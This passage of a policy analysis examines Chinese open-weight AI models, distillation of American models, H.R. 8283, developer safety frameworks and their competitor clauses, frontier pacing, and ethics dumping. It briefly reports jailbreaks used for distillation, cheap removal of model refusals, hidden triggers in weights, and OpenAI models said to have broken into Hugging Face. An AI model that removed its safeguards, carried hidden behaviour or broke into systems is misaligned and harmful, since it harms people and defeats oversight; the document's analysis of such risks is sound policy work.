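The term "Chinese-developed" also needs a definition. One based on weights would cover Composer 2 but not Inkling, which Thinking Machines trained itself, partly on Kimi's answers. One that also counted training on a Chinese model's answers would cover Inkling and models trained on Nvidia's synthetic datasets, which might leave contractors with few good open-weight models. The right definition depends on what the government fears. A hidden trigger in the weights would be a reason to exclude Composer 2, but there is much less evidence that such a trigger could pass into Inkling through Kimi's answers.

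### A general ban and the First Amendment

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving earlier attempts at de facto bans on foreign open models. Zhang (2026) covered that report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Supporters of competition in the debate objected that American companies increasingly rely on these models because they're cheaper and nearly as good. By mid-October the US government had settled for technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

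A general ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights for what it publishes in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An American who wants to download Kimi could argue that published weights deserve the same protection.

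The government would answer that weights are more like a machine than a text. People don't read them to learn the developer's opinions, and courts give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Courts have not settled which analogy applies to weights.

The government's most useful recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the Court relied on the danger that China could obtain TikTok's data on its American users. Qwen running on Airbnb's American servers sends no such data to Alibaba, so the government would need a different justification, such as evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

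Procurement bans mostly avoid this problem, because an agency that refuses to install DeepSeek on its own computers doesn't stop anyone else from publishing, downloading or studying it.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Entry rules bind companies that obey the law, but critics object that attackers will ignore them. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, for example, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source penetration testing tool, which searches a network for ways in. Chinese developers built the tool, and it ran on a DeepSeek model.

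If South Korea had already forbidden its banks to use Chinese models, the attacker could still have run the same tool against them. An American ban would have made no difference either. The breaches are good evidence that Chinese models can help criminals, but they are no reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service.

Attackers can also cheaply remove a downloaded model's refusals. The chairmen's report estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. An entry rule can't make this more expensive for someone outside the country, or for someone inside it who is already willing to commit a serious crime.

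Supporters of entry rules can reply that they have other aims, such as avoiding dependence on Chinese developers. That dependence can be judged by how quickly a company could switch. DoorDash's estimates range from almost immediately to six months, which is a better argument for restricting systems that are hard to replace than for a general ban.

Another aim is to avoid hidden behaviour. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An agency writing software for a Tibetan-language broadcaster might get less secure code as a result, though a restaurant chain probably never would. Blocking the model protects the agency even if criminals elsewhere keep using it.

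Governments also want suppliers they can trust. They routinely refuse equipment from companies that a rival state could pressure, without having to prove that any particular device is faulty. An agency can apply the same policy to AI models, and it bears much of the resulting burden itself. If the rule also covers a contractor or power company, that company has a stronger claim to see the evidence behind it.

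None of these responses would have helped the South Korean banks. Better security might have helped, and so might measures that kept the attacker's model from becoming so capable.

### Making models harder to distil

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American providers detect distillation by watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. The second sign is aimed at Chinese developers who, the agencies allege, buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

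According to the advisory, blocking accounts is not enough because requests also arrive through cloud companies, services that offer many models, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". When a provider closes one route, software automatically switches to another. If a developer splits its requests evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of the campaign, and that quarter may look like ordinary heavy use. The agencies therefore want providers to compare what they see.

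They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A distiller that gets an error message knows it has been caught and can open another account. If it gets slightly worse answers instead, it may train on them without noticing. But according to the advisory, Chinese developers already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

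Providers also limit how much of a model's reasoning customers can see. In October, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which restricts how customers can edit a conversation's history. Zhou explains that this makes it harder to extract structured reasoning. Customers who can rewrite earlier turns can try to get the model to show its reasoning by making it look as if it had already been doing so. Anthropic also isolated its models more strictly from one another.

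### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. It describes campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios promised that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify such campaigns, PBS reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

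He also warned, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Some may do so, but distilled models usually learn few refusals even when developers don't try to remove them.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and for specific ways to hold offenders accountable. On 15 April, Bill Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced a bill on accountability in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

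The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department identifies foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts for them.
2. It publishes the attackers' names on a website.
3. Within 210 days, an interagency committee votes on whether to add offenders to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.
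4. The president may freeze offenders' assets in the United States.

Under the bill, extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid training another model on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as a burst of requests that coincides with another model's development. The bill protects only closed models with American owners and applies only to foreign offenders, so an American competitor that broke Anthropic's terms in the same way would face no penalty under it.

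In the introduced text, the vote on the Entity List appears to cover only attacks after the State Department finishes its assessment. A Chinese developer that stopped by then could avoid the vote, though the president could still freeze its assets for earlier attacks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended version of the bill on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*) by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026). Huizenga later offered its full text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal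 guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

Hansen argues that H.R. 8283 would give the United States more time to develop its models safely, and cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Delaying Chinese competitors could reduce the pressure to rush, but the bill doesn't require American developers to use the time for safety work.

Critics mostly object to how the bill defines an attack. The Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. If a provider added a ban on training, a previously permissible research project in Seoul or Paris could become a model extraction attack. The article suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, publishing a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, and explicitly protecting open-source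 work and safety research. With these changes, the bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

According to Zhou, as of October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list but still released GLM-5.3, which NIST's testers ranked as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Nobody knows how good the model would have been without the listing. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but it doesn't bar Americans from downloading what Z.ai publishes.

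### What has slowed Chinese developers

The best evidence that any of these measures work comes from a Reuters story of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It covers both the providers' safeguards and a Commerce Department rule that took effect a week earlier. The rule requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

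| Reported delay | Blamed on | Who says so | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Partly safeguards against distillation | Two unnamed people on the delay, one of them on the cause | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The November computing rule | One unnamed person | Forecast |
| Moonshot's work has slowed | Safeguards against distillation | One unnamed person | Yes, by an unstated amount |
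| Moonshot's releases come 12 months apart or more, instead of six | Complete loss of overseas computing | Unnamed people | Forecast, only if access ends entirely |
| Tencent's next model is late | Chip limits | Tencent on the delay, an outside analyst on the cause | Yes |

The row on Tencent comes from EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which reports the views of Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research.

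The delays that sources attribute to anti-distillation safeguards had already begun when Reuters published, but the effects of the November rule were still predictions. Older chip limits may have contributed to both. The sources are anonymous, and someone at a developer that has missed its target has a reason to blame Washington. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, and a project of that size could easily run late without outside interference.

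Z.ai's latest release also makes the delay look less serious. Three days before the Reuters story, the company published GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that's true, importers already have something close to what they were waiting for.

According to the same Reuters story, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to copy. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguards work, since Moonshot probably wouldn't have switched otherwise. It also means that two careful providers can't stop distillation while others offer comparable models to copy. Moonshot is adapting to the chip rule in a similar way, by looking for more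 computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Slower releases can increase the average lag. Suppose a developer's new model is always six months behind the best American one at release. If the developer releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six to 12 months between releases and averages nine. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows from six to 18 months and averages 12.

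Doubling the interval therefore adds three months on average. Importers and attackers would face a shorter delay if only one developer slowed down, because they could switch to the newest Chinese model. A delay would also not affect models that are already public, including the one used against the South Korean banks.

### Who pays for the restrictions

Providers that look for distillers will also catch honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 of them belong to distillers, the number Anthropic reported in February. A detector that finds 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else would flag

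24,000 × 0.90 + 9,976,000 × 0.005 = 21,600 + 49,880 = 71,480

accounts, and about 70% of those would be honest. The 10 million and the error rates are invented, but when offenders are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people.

A customer wrongly suspected of distillation can complain if the provider closes their account, but not if it secretly gives them worse answers, because that method only works if nobody notices. A hospital or an engineering firm could rely on those answers for weeks. Providers would do better to reserve altered answers for accounts with several independent signs of fraud, even if they miss some distillers.

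Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives ordinary users of a way to check how it reached an answer, and researchers of data for studying whether models reason honestly.

Entry rules also burden smaller companies more than large ones. DoorDash can assign engineers to replace a model, but a start-up with three employees may have chosen Qwen because it couldn't afford anything else. A general ban would also hamper research that uncovers problems in these models. The experiments on inherited deletion habits and weakened refusals both used Qwen, and CAISI has to download Chinese models before it can test them. A research exemption like the one in the No Adversarial AI Act would remove much of this obstacle to research if it also covered researchers outside government.

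### Open-weight models built under stricter rules

Companies would give up Chinese models more readily if they had replacements that were as good and as cheap. Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that the House report matters because it identifies the risks of the United States not competing seriously in low-cost open models. The committees asked whether current policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that advanced in Congress in September and would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks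 of Chinese ones.

Unlike a ban, this approach could give C an alternative to B's model. If A published a model with lasting protections, such as filtered training data, along with its test results and training records, C could build on that model instead. The model C sells would then be based on one developed under the process rule.

Attackers could download A's model too. A model that only matched the best existing open model would add much less to what they already have than one that surpassed it. Matching it might be enough to win over companies like Airbnb, as long as the price was similar. But careful testing takes time and money, and importers may not wait if a better Chinese model appears in the meantime.

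An American model is also not necessarily safer, since no federal law requires testing during training and a cheap model could easily fall below the states' compute thresholds. If the government helps pay for such a model, it can demand the tests and records in return, as South Korea did with its five teams.

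## What a developer's own rules achieve when others do not follow them

Developers can also require themselves to run tests and keep records, through rules set out in safety frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous levels of ability and the protections a model needs before it reaches them. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

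In the hypothetical chain, A's promise does not stop B from releasing a comparable model with fewer protections. A then has to decide whether to keep a rule that costs it money and may no longer prevent anyone from getting the capability.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI has the most explicit policy for this situation. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision with advice from an internal safety group. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism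 as soon as it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended certain protections for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers did too. This condition was broader than OpenAI's clause because it applied from the start, without needing a particular release to trigger it. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dates from April 2026. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it is an improvement overall but still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

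Anthropic reserved a right like OpenAI's in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. TIME magazine reported that the company now promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. An appendix on competitors remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

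| Developer | When competitors matter | Who decides | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | That OpenAI has adjusted its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections (earlier version) | Google DeepMind, internally | Limited external accountability |
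| Anthropic | Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic's leadership | Risk reports, with some external review |

OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to loosen its rules when a competitor is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay can make its conduct stricter, but only when no competitor is ahead. Each company judges for itself whether its condition holds. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it leaves largely open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

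### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic's original promise was stronger than its current one. In 2023 the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do alone, which is mainly to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

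The main reason was competition. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous but couldn't confirm it either. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some protections planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any one company to achieve alone.

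Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that point approached. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that alarms people. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company was always free to revise its policy, so the pause was never binding like a law. A promise the company expected to break would also have misled governments that relied on it. But Anthropic could have kept the thresholds and publicly disclosed each time it passed one without adequate protections.

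The new condition for a delay also has a weakness, because it applies only to the company leading the race. If every developer adopted it, all but one would be excused, and the leader might not be sure it was ahead. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning. If he is right, Anthropic already meets the requirement to be in the lead, and the rest of the condition depends on how large its leaders think the risk is.

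### Marginal risk

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote both rely on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose hackers using existing tools would cause 100 serious break-ins a year, and the number would rise to 103 if A released its model without safeguards. The marginal risk of the release is three break-ins a year, even if hackers used A's model for half of the 103, because most of those break-ins would have happened anyway with other tools.

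The argument can be sound for a single release if the alternative is equally good, equally easy to use and permanently available. Published weights stay available, but a competitor that runs its model on its own servers might strengthen its filters next month. A would then have loosened its rules to match a standard the competitor no longer uses.

The trouble starts when every developer reasons this way. Suppose each one accepts a release that adds up to 3% to the harm already possible. After A's release, the baseline is 103 break-ins, and the next developer may add 3% of that. After 20 such releases, the total is

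100 × 1.03²⁰ ≈ 181

Break-ins have risen by 81% without any developer breaking its own rule. A fixed baseline, such as the harm that was possible on a certain date, would prevent this, but DeepSeek's release policy and the EU code's exemption from theft protection both use moving baselines.

Marginal risk is also the wrong measure for accidents, because their risks add up across developers. A hacker needs only one good model, so a second adds little to the risk of misuse. But if A and B each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model during development, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. B's carelessness is therefore no reason for A to skip its own tests. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause could still be right, because it depends on what a paused developer would lose.

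### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

The best recent test of one developer's restraint began on 7 April 2026. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that day but withheld it from commercial release. The company gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and by the end of September both Anthropic and CAISI had published assessments of it.

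Fasano and colleagues class both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as models with strong abilities to build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish without human help. That is a weaker claim than saying the two models are equal, and most of the other evidence suggests that they aren't.

CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but that ranking doesn't show how close it came to closed models. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai claims to have more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored about 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 would need well over double GLM-5.2's score to match it.

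Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would mean that GLM-5.3 in mid-August matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but was behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

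Part of the confusion comes from not separating the ability to find a flaw from the ability to build an attack that exploits it, which is usually harder. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Similar claims had circulated about GLM-5.2 in June, and eWeek concluded that independent tests supported them for detecting flaws but not for building exploits.

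Hackers could therefore download a model of the same kind as Mythos Preview within about five months, though it was probably weaker. Z.ai and Anthropic both have an interest in making GLM-5.3 sound formidable. Z.ai wants customers, and Anthropic can use a dangerous foreign competitor to justify its caution and its support for export controls.

The difference in safeguards is clearer. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai defends wide access, however, and Baptista and Chen report that it told Reuters advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Few of these could have joined Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

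According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 came out only about two months after GLM-5.2. A developer that withholds a model therefore can't rely on a competitor's next large training run as a sign that the competitor is about to catch up.

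GLM-5.3 also comes close to the situation OpenAI's clause describes. To stay "more protective" than Z.ai, OpenAI would need safeguards that fail less than 64% of the time against simple attacks, which is a very low standard. The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk offers more protection. GLM-5.3 is probably less capable than the best American models, so releasing one of those models with equally poor safeguards would violate that condition.

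### What five months can buy

The delay helped only if defenders repaired software in the meantime. Suppose they fix a constant share r of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After n months, the share still exposed is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the monthly repair rate r is 15%, about 44% of the systems are still exposed after five months, because 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. The other 56% have been repaired by then, but they would have been open to attack if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The repair rates below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the rate.

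| Fixed each month | Exposed after 1 month | After 5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 54% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 14% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 1% |

Doubling the repair rate from 15% to 30% during a five-month delay does as much good as extending the delay to 11 months at the old rate. A developer that withholds a model could therefore achieve a lot by helping slow organisations install fixes.

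The formula underestimates exposure because it assumes that no new flaws appear. If new flaws expose another 3% of the original number of systems each month, about 55% are exposed after five months at a monthly repair rate of 15%. The share never falls below 20%, because at that level repairs only keep up with new flaws.

Defenders in Project Glasswing found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but someone still had to write each fix and install it on every affected machine. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview, because AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw.

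UK AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act. In its tests, April's closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability to date, so the lag that followed mattered more than earlier ones.

### Pacing the whole frontier

Withholding a model delays its misuse, but it doesn't slow competitors who are building the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore called in September for everyone to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United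 States seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for American legislation in November. It has five parts:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
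5. The government can restrain the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China would catch up by arguing that the United States can slow China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. To slow China, he supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which concern chips and the equipment for making them.

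Anthropic treats copying as part of the same problem. In a post, it describes two possible scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens export controls and disrupts distillation, so democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States doesn't act and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks cooperation with China on safety is most likely in the first scenario.

How long the American lead would last depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a new rule adds three months to each generation of models. If a Chinese developer keeps its own pace, the lead is gone after two generations. If it relies on distilling American models, it slows down too, because it can't distil a model that hasn't been built. Measures against copying would lengthen the lead over a developer that relies on distillation but do little against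 one that keeps its own pace, for which the United States would need limits on chips or an agreement with China. The mixed evidence on distillation puts Chinese developers somewhere between the two.

Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to the September essay because he doesn't want the company that is winning the race, and preparing to sell its shares to the public, to set the pace. The November outline partly addresses his objection because Congress would make the rules, but a leading developer would still have drafted the first version.

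Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them, for example because job candidates ask about them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also leads its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that the approach works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, though a company far behind would probably have little influence.

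### Capabilities a developer takes in

The speed limit in Amodei's outline is a process rule, so companies could weaken it by importing models. An American company that had to wait before using its newest model to build the next one could use a Chinese model in the meantime. That model would usually be a few months behind, which limits the benefit, but the company could modify it freely.

Developers' own frameworks leave a similar gap because they deal mainly with the models a developer builds or deploys itself. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of covered models it has deployed externally. It also assesses some covered models it uses internally for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has headings for its roadmap, risk reports, governance and competitors, but none for models or data obtained from others.

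If a developer trains on purchased synthetic data, its tests of the finished model should detect any dangerous ability the data added. But those tests can't show whether the supplier generated the data with a model that would have failed the developer's own rules. Outsiders can't judge this from OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra either, because it mentions "third-party models" without naming them.

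Anthropic's earlier promise not to "train or deploy" dangerous models without protections would have barred it from selling a dangerous model it had downloaded, unless it added those protections. A promise that covered only training would have allowed the sale. Running the downloaded model privately for research would arguably have been neither training nor deployment, so the promise may not have covered it.

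An acquisition can bring in both a finished model and the people who know how it was made. SpaceX, for example, agreed to buy Cursor, whose main model was derived from Moonshot's Kimi. A developer with a strict framework could make a similar purchase and test the product before selling it under its own name. It would still have kept its promise about its own training runs, even though it would be acquiring the results of another company's training.

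A developer could close most of this gap by treating anything it imports like a model it trained itself. It would run its usual tests before internal use and ask the supplier for training and test records. For Kimi or Qwen, it would probably have to accept incomplete records or do without the model. Many developers would find that too expensive, particularly if their competitors didn't do the same.

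## Ethics dumping and the argument against importing its results

A developer may think it wrong to benefit from work that its own rules forbid, and so have a reason to refuse an imported model even if the model passes every test and comes with full records. Medical and biological researchers have argued for years about a similar problem called ethics dumping, in which people from a country with strict research rules do objectionable research in a country with weaker ones.

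### From a funding call to a code of conduct

In trade, dumping means exporting goods at lower prices than they sell for at home, as Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares explain in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries* (2017). The word entered research policy through a European Commission call for project proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*. The call defined ethics dumping as exporting research practices that Europeans would not accept at home on ethical grounds. Most accounts date the term to 2013, and a few to 2014.

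The Commission then funded the TRUST Project, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and set out to collect typical cases and write a global code of conduct. According to Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, a case had to meet three criteria:

1. The project took place in a low- or middle-income country, with at least one partner from a high-income country.
2. It included an activity that the partner's home country would have prohibited, severely restricted or considered unethical.
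3. It harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, communities, institutions, animals or the environment.

Researchers can engage in ethics dumping without meaning to avoid a rule. Schroeder's *What is ethics dumping?* also includes people who lower their standards because they believe they are helping, and people who don't know how to work in an unfamiliar culture. In one US-funded study of cervical cancer prevention in India, 141,000 women in the comparison group received no screening, and 254 women in that group died of the disease. American rules would have required screening for all 141,000, though nobody can say how many deaths it would have prevented.

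The project's code, the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, has 23 short articles grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty. It forbids double standards. In animal research, for example, the stricter country's welfare rules apply wherever the work takes place. In 2018 the Commission adopted the code for Horizon 2020, its research fund of about €80 billion (Nordling, 2018, *Europe’s biggest research fund cracks down on ‘ethics dumping’*).

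### Baboons in Nairobi

A British professor of movement neuroscience experimented on wild-caught baboons at an institute in Nairobi to study strokes, spinal cord injuries and motor neurone disease. *The Use of Non-human Primates in Research* (Chatfield and Morton, 2018) reports that he accepted that Britain would not have permitted the experiments. British rules normally exclude wild-caught animals, and none of the 2,466 primates used in British experiments in 2014 came from the wild.

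The baboons bore the harm. The professor argued that capturing animals after four or five years in the wild was better than breeding them in captivity. The institute said that baboons were pests and that people would have killed these ones anyway. After an animal rights group obtained undercover footage, newspapers covered the story and students petitioned the university, which stopped the experiments in 2014. Publicity ended the work, and no regulator in either country seems to have played a part.

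It is harder to show that strict rules generally push such research abroad. Primate use in the EU fell from almost 10,000 animals in 2008 to about 6,000 in 2011 while it grew elsewhere, and Chatfield and Morton connect the fall to a strict 2010 EU directive. But member states did not have to apply the directive until January 2013, so it can explain little of the earlier fall. Testimony from individual scientists is more direct. One neuroscientist said red tape had driven her to China. Kenya also had obvious gaps in oversight, since 28 of 39 leading institutions in a 2011 survey had no committee to review animal experiments.

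### Golden Rice in Hunan

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains β-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 2008 Guangwen Tang of Tufts University in the United States ran a trial in Hunan province to measure how well schoolchildren converted the β-carotene. The consent form mentioned β-carotene but not genetic modification, according to Retraction Watch's *Rice researcher in ethics scrape threatens journal with lawsuit over coming retraction* (2014). NPR's *Golden rice study violated ethical rules, Tufts says* (2013) reports that Chinese journalists found an email in which a Chinese official on the project explained the omission by saying he had considered the subject "too sensitive".

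Accounts differ on how many children ate the rice and for how long. Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) write in *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* that 72 children ate 60 grams of the rice every day for 21 days. According to a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *China sacks officials involved in GM rice test*, 25 children ate it on a single day.

Unlike the baboon experiments, the trial was probably not an attempt to escape a rule at home. Tufts' ethics committee had approved the study, so American consent rules applied in Hunan too. Supervision from a distance failed to stop the researchers from breaking those rules and Chinese ones as well. Chemistry World's *Three Chinese researchers sacked* reports that nobody had applied for permission to import the rice.

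The researchers wronged the children and their parents by withholding information they were entitled to, although Tufts said nobody had questioned the children's safety. Each child eventually received 80,000 yuan in compensation, according to Liao and colleagues. Three Chinese researchers lost their jobs, and Tufts barred Tang from research on people for two years.

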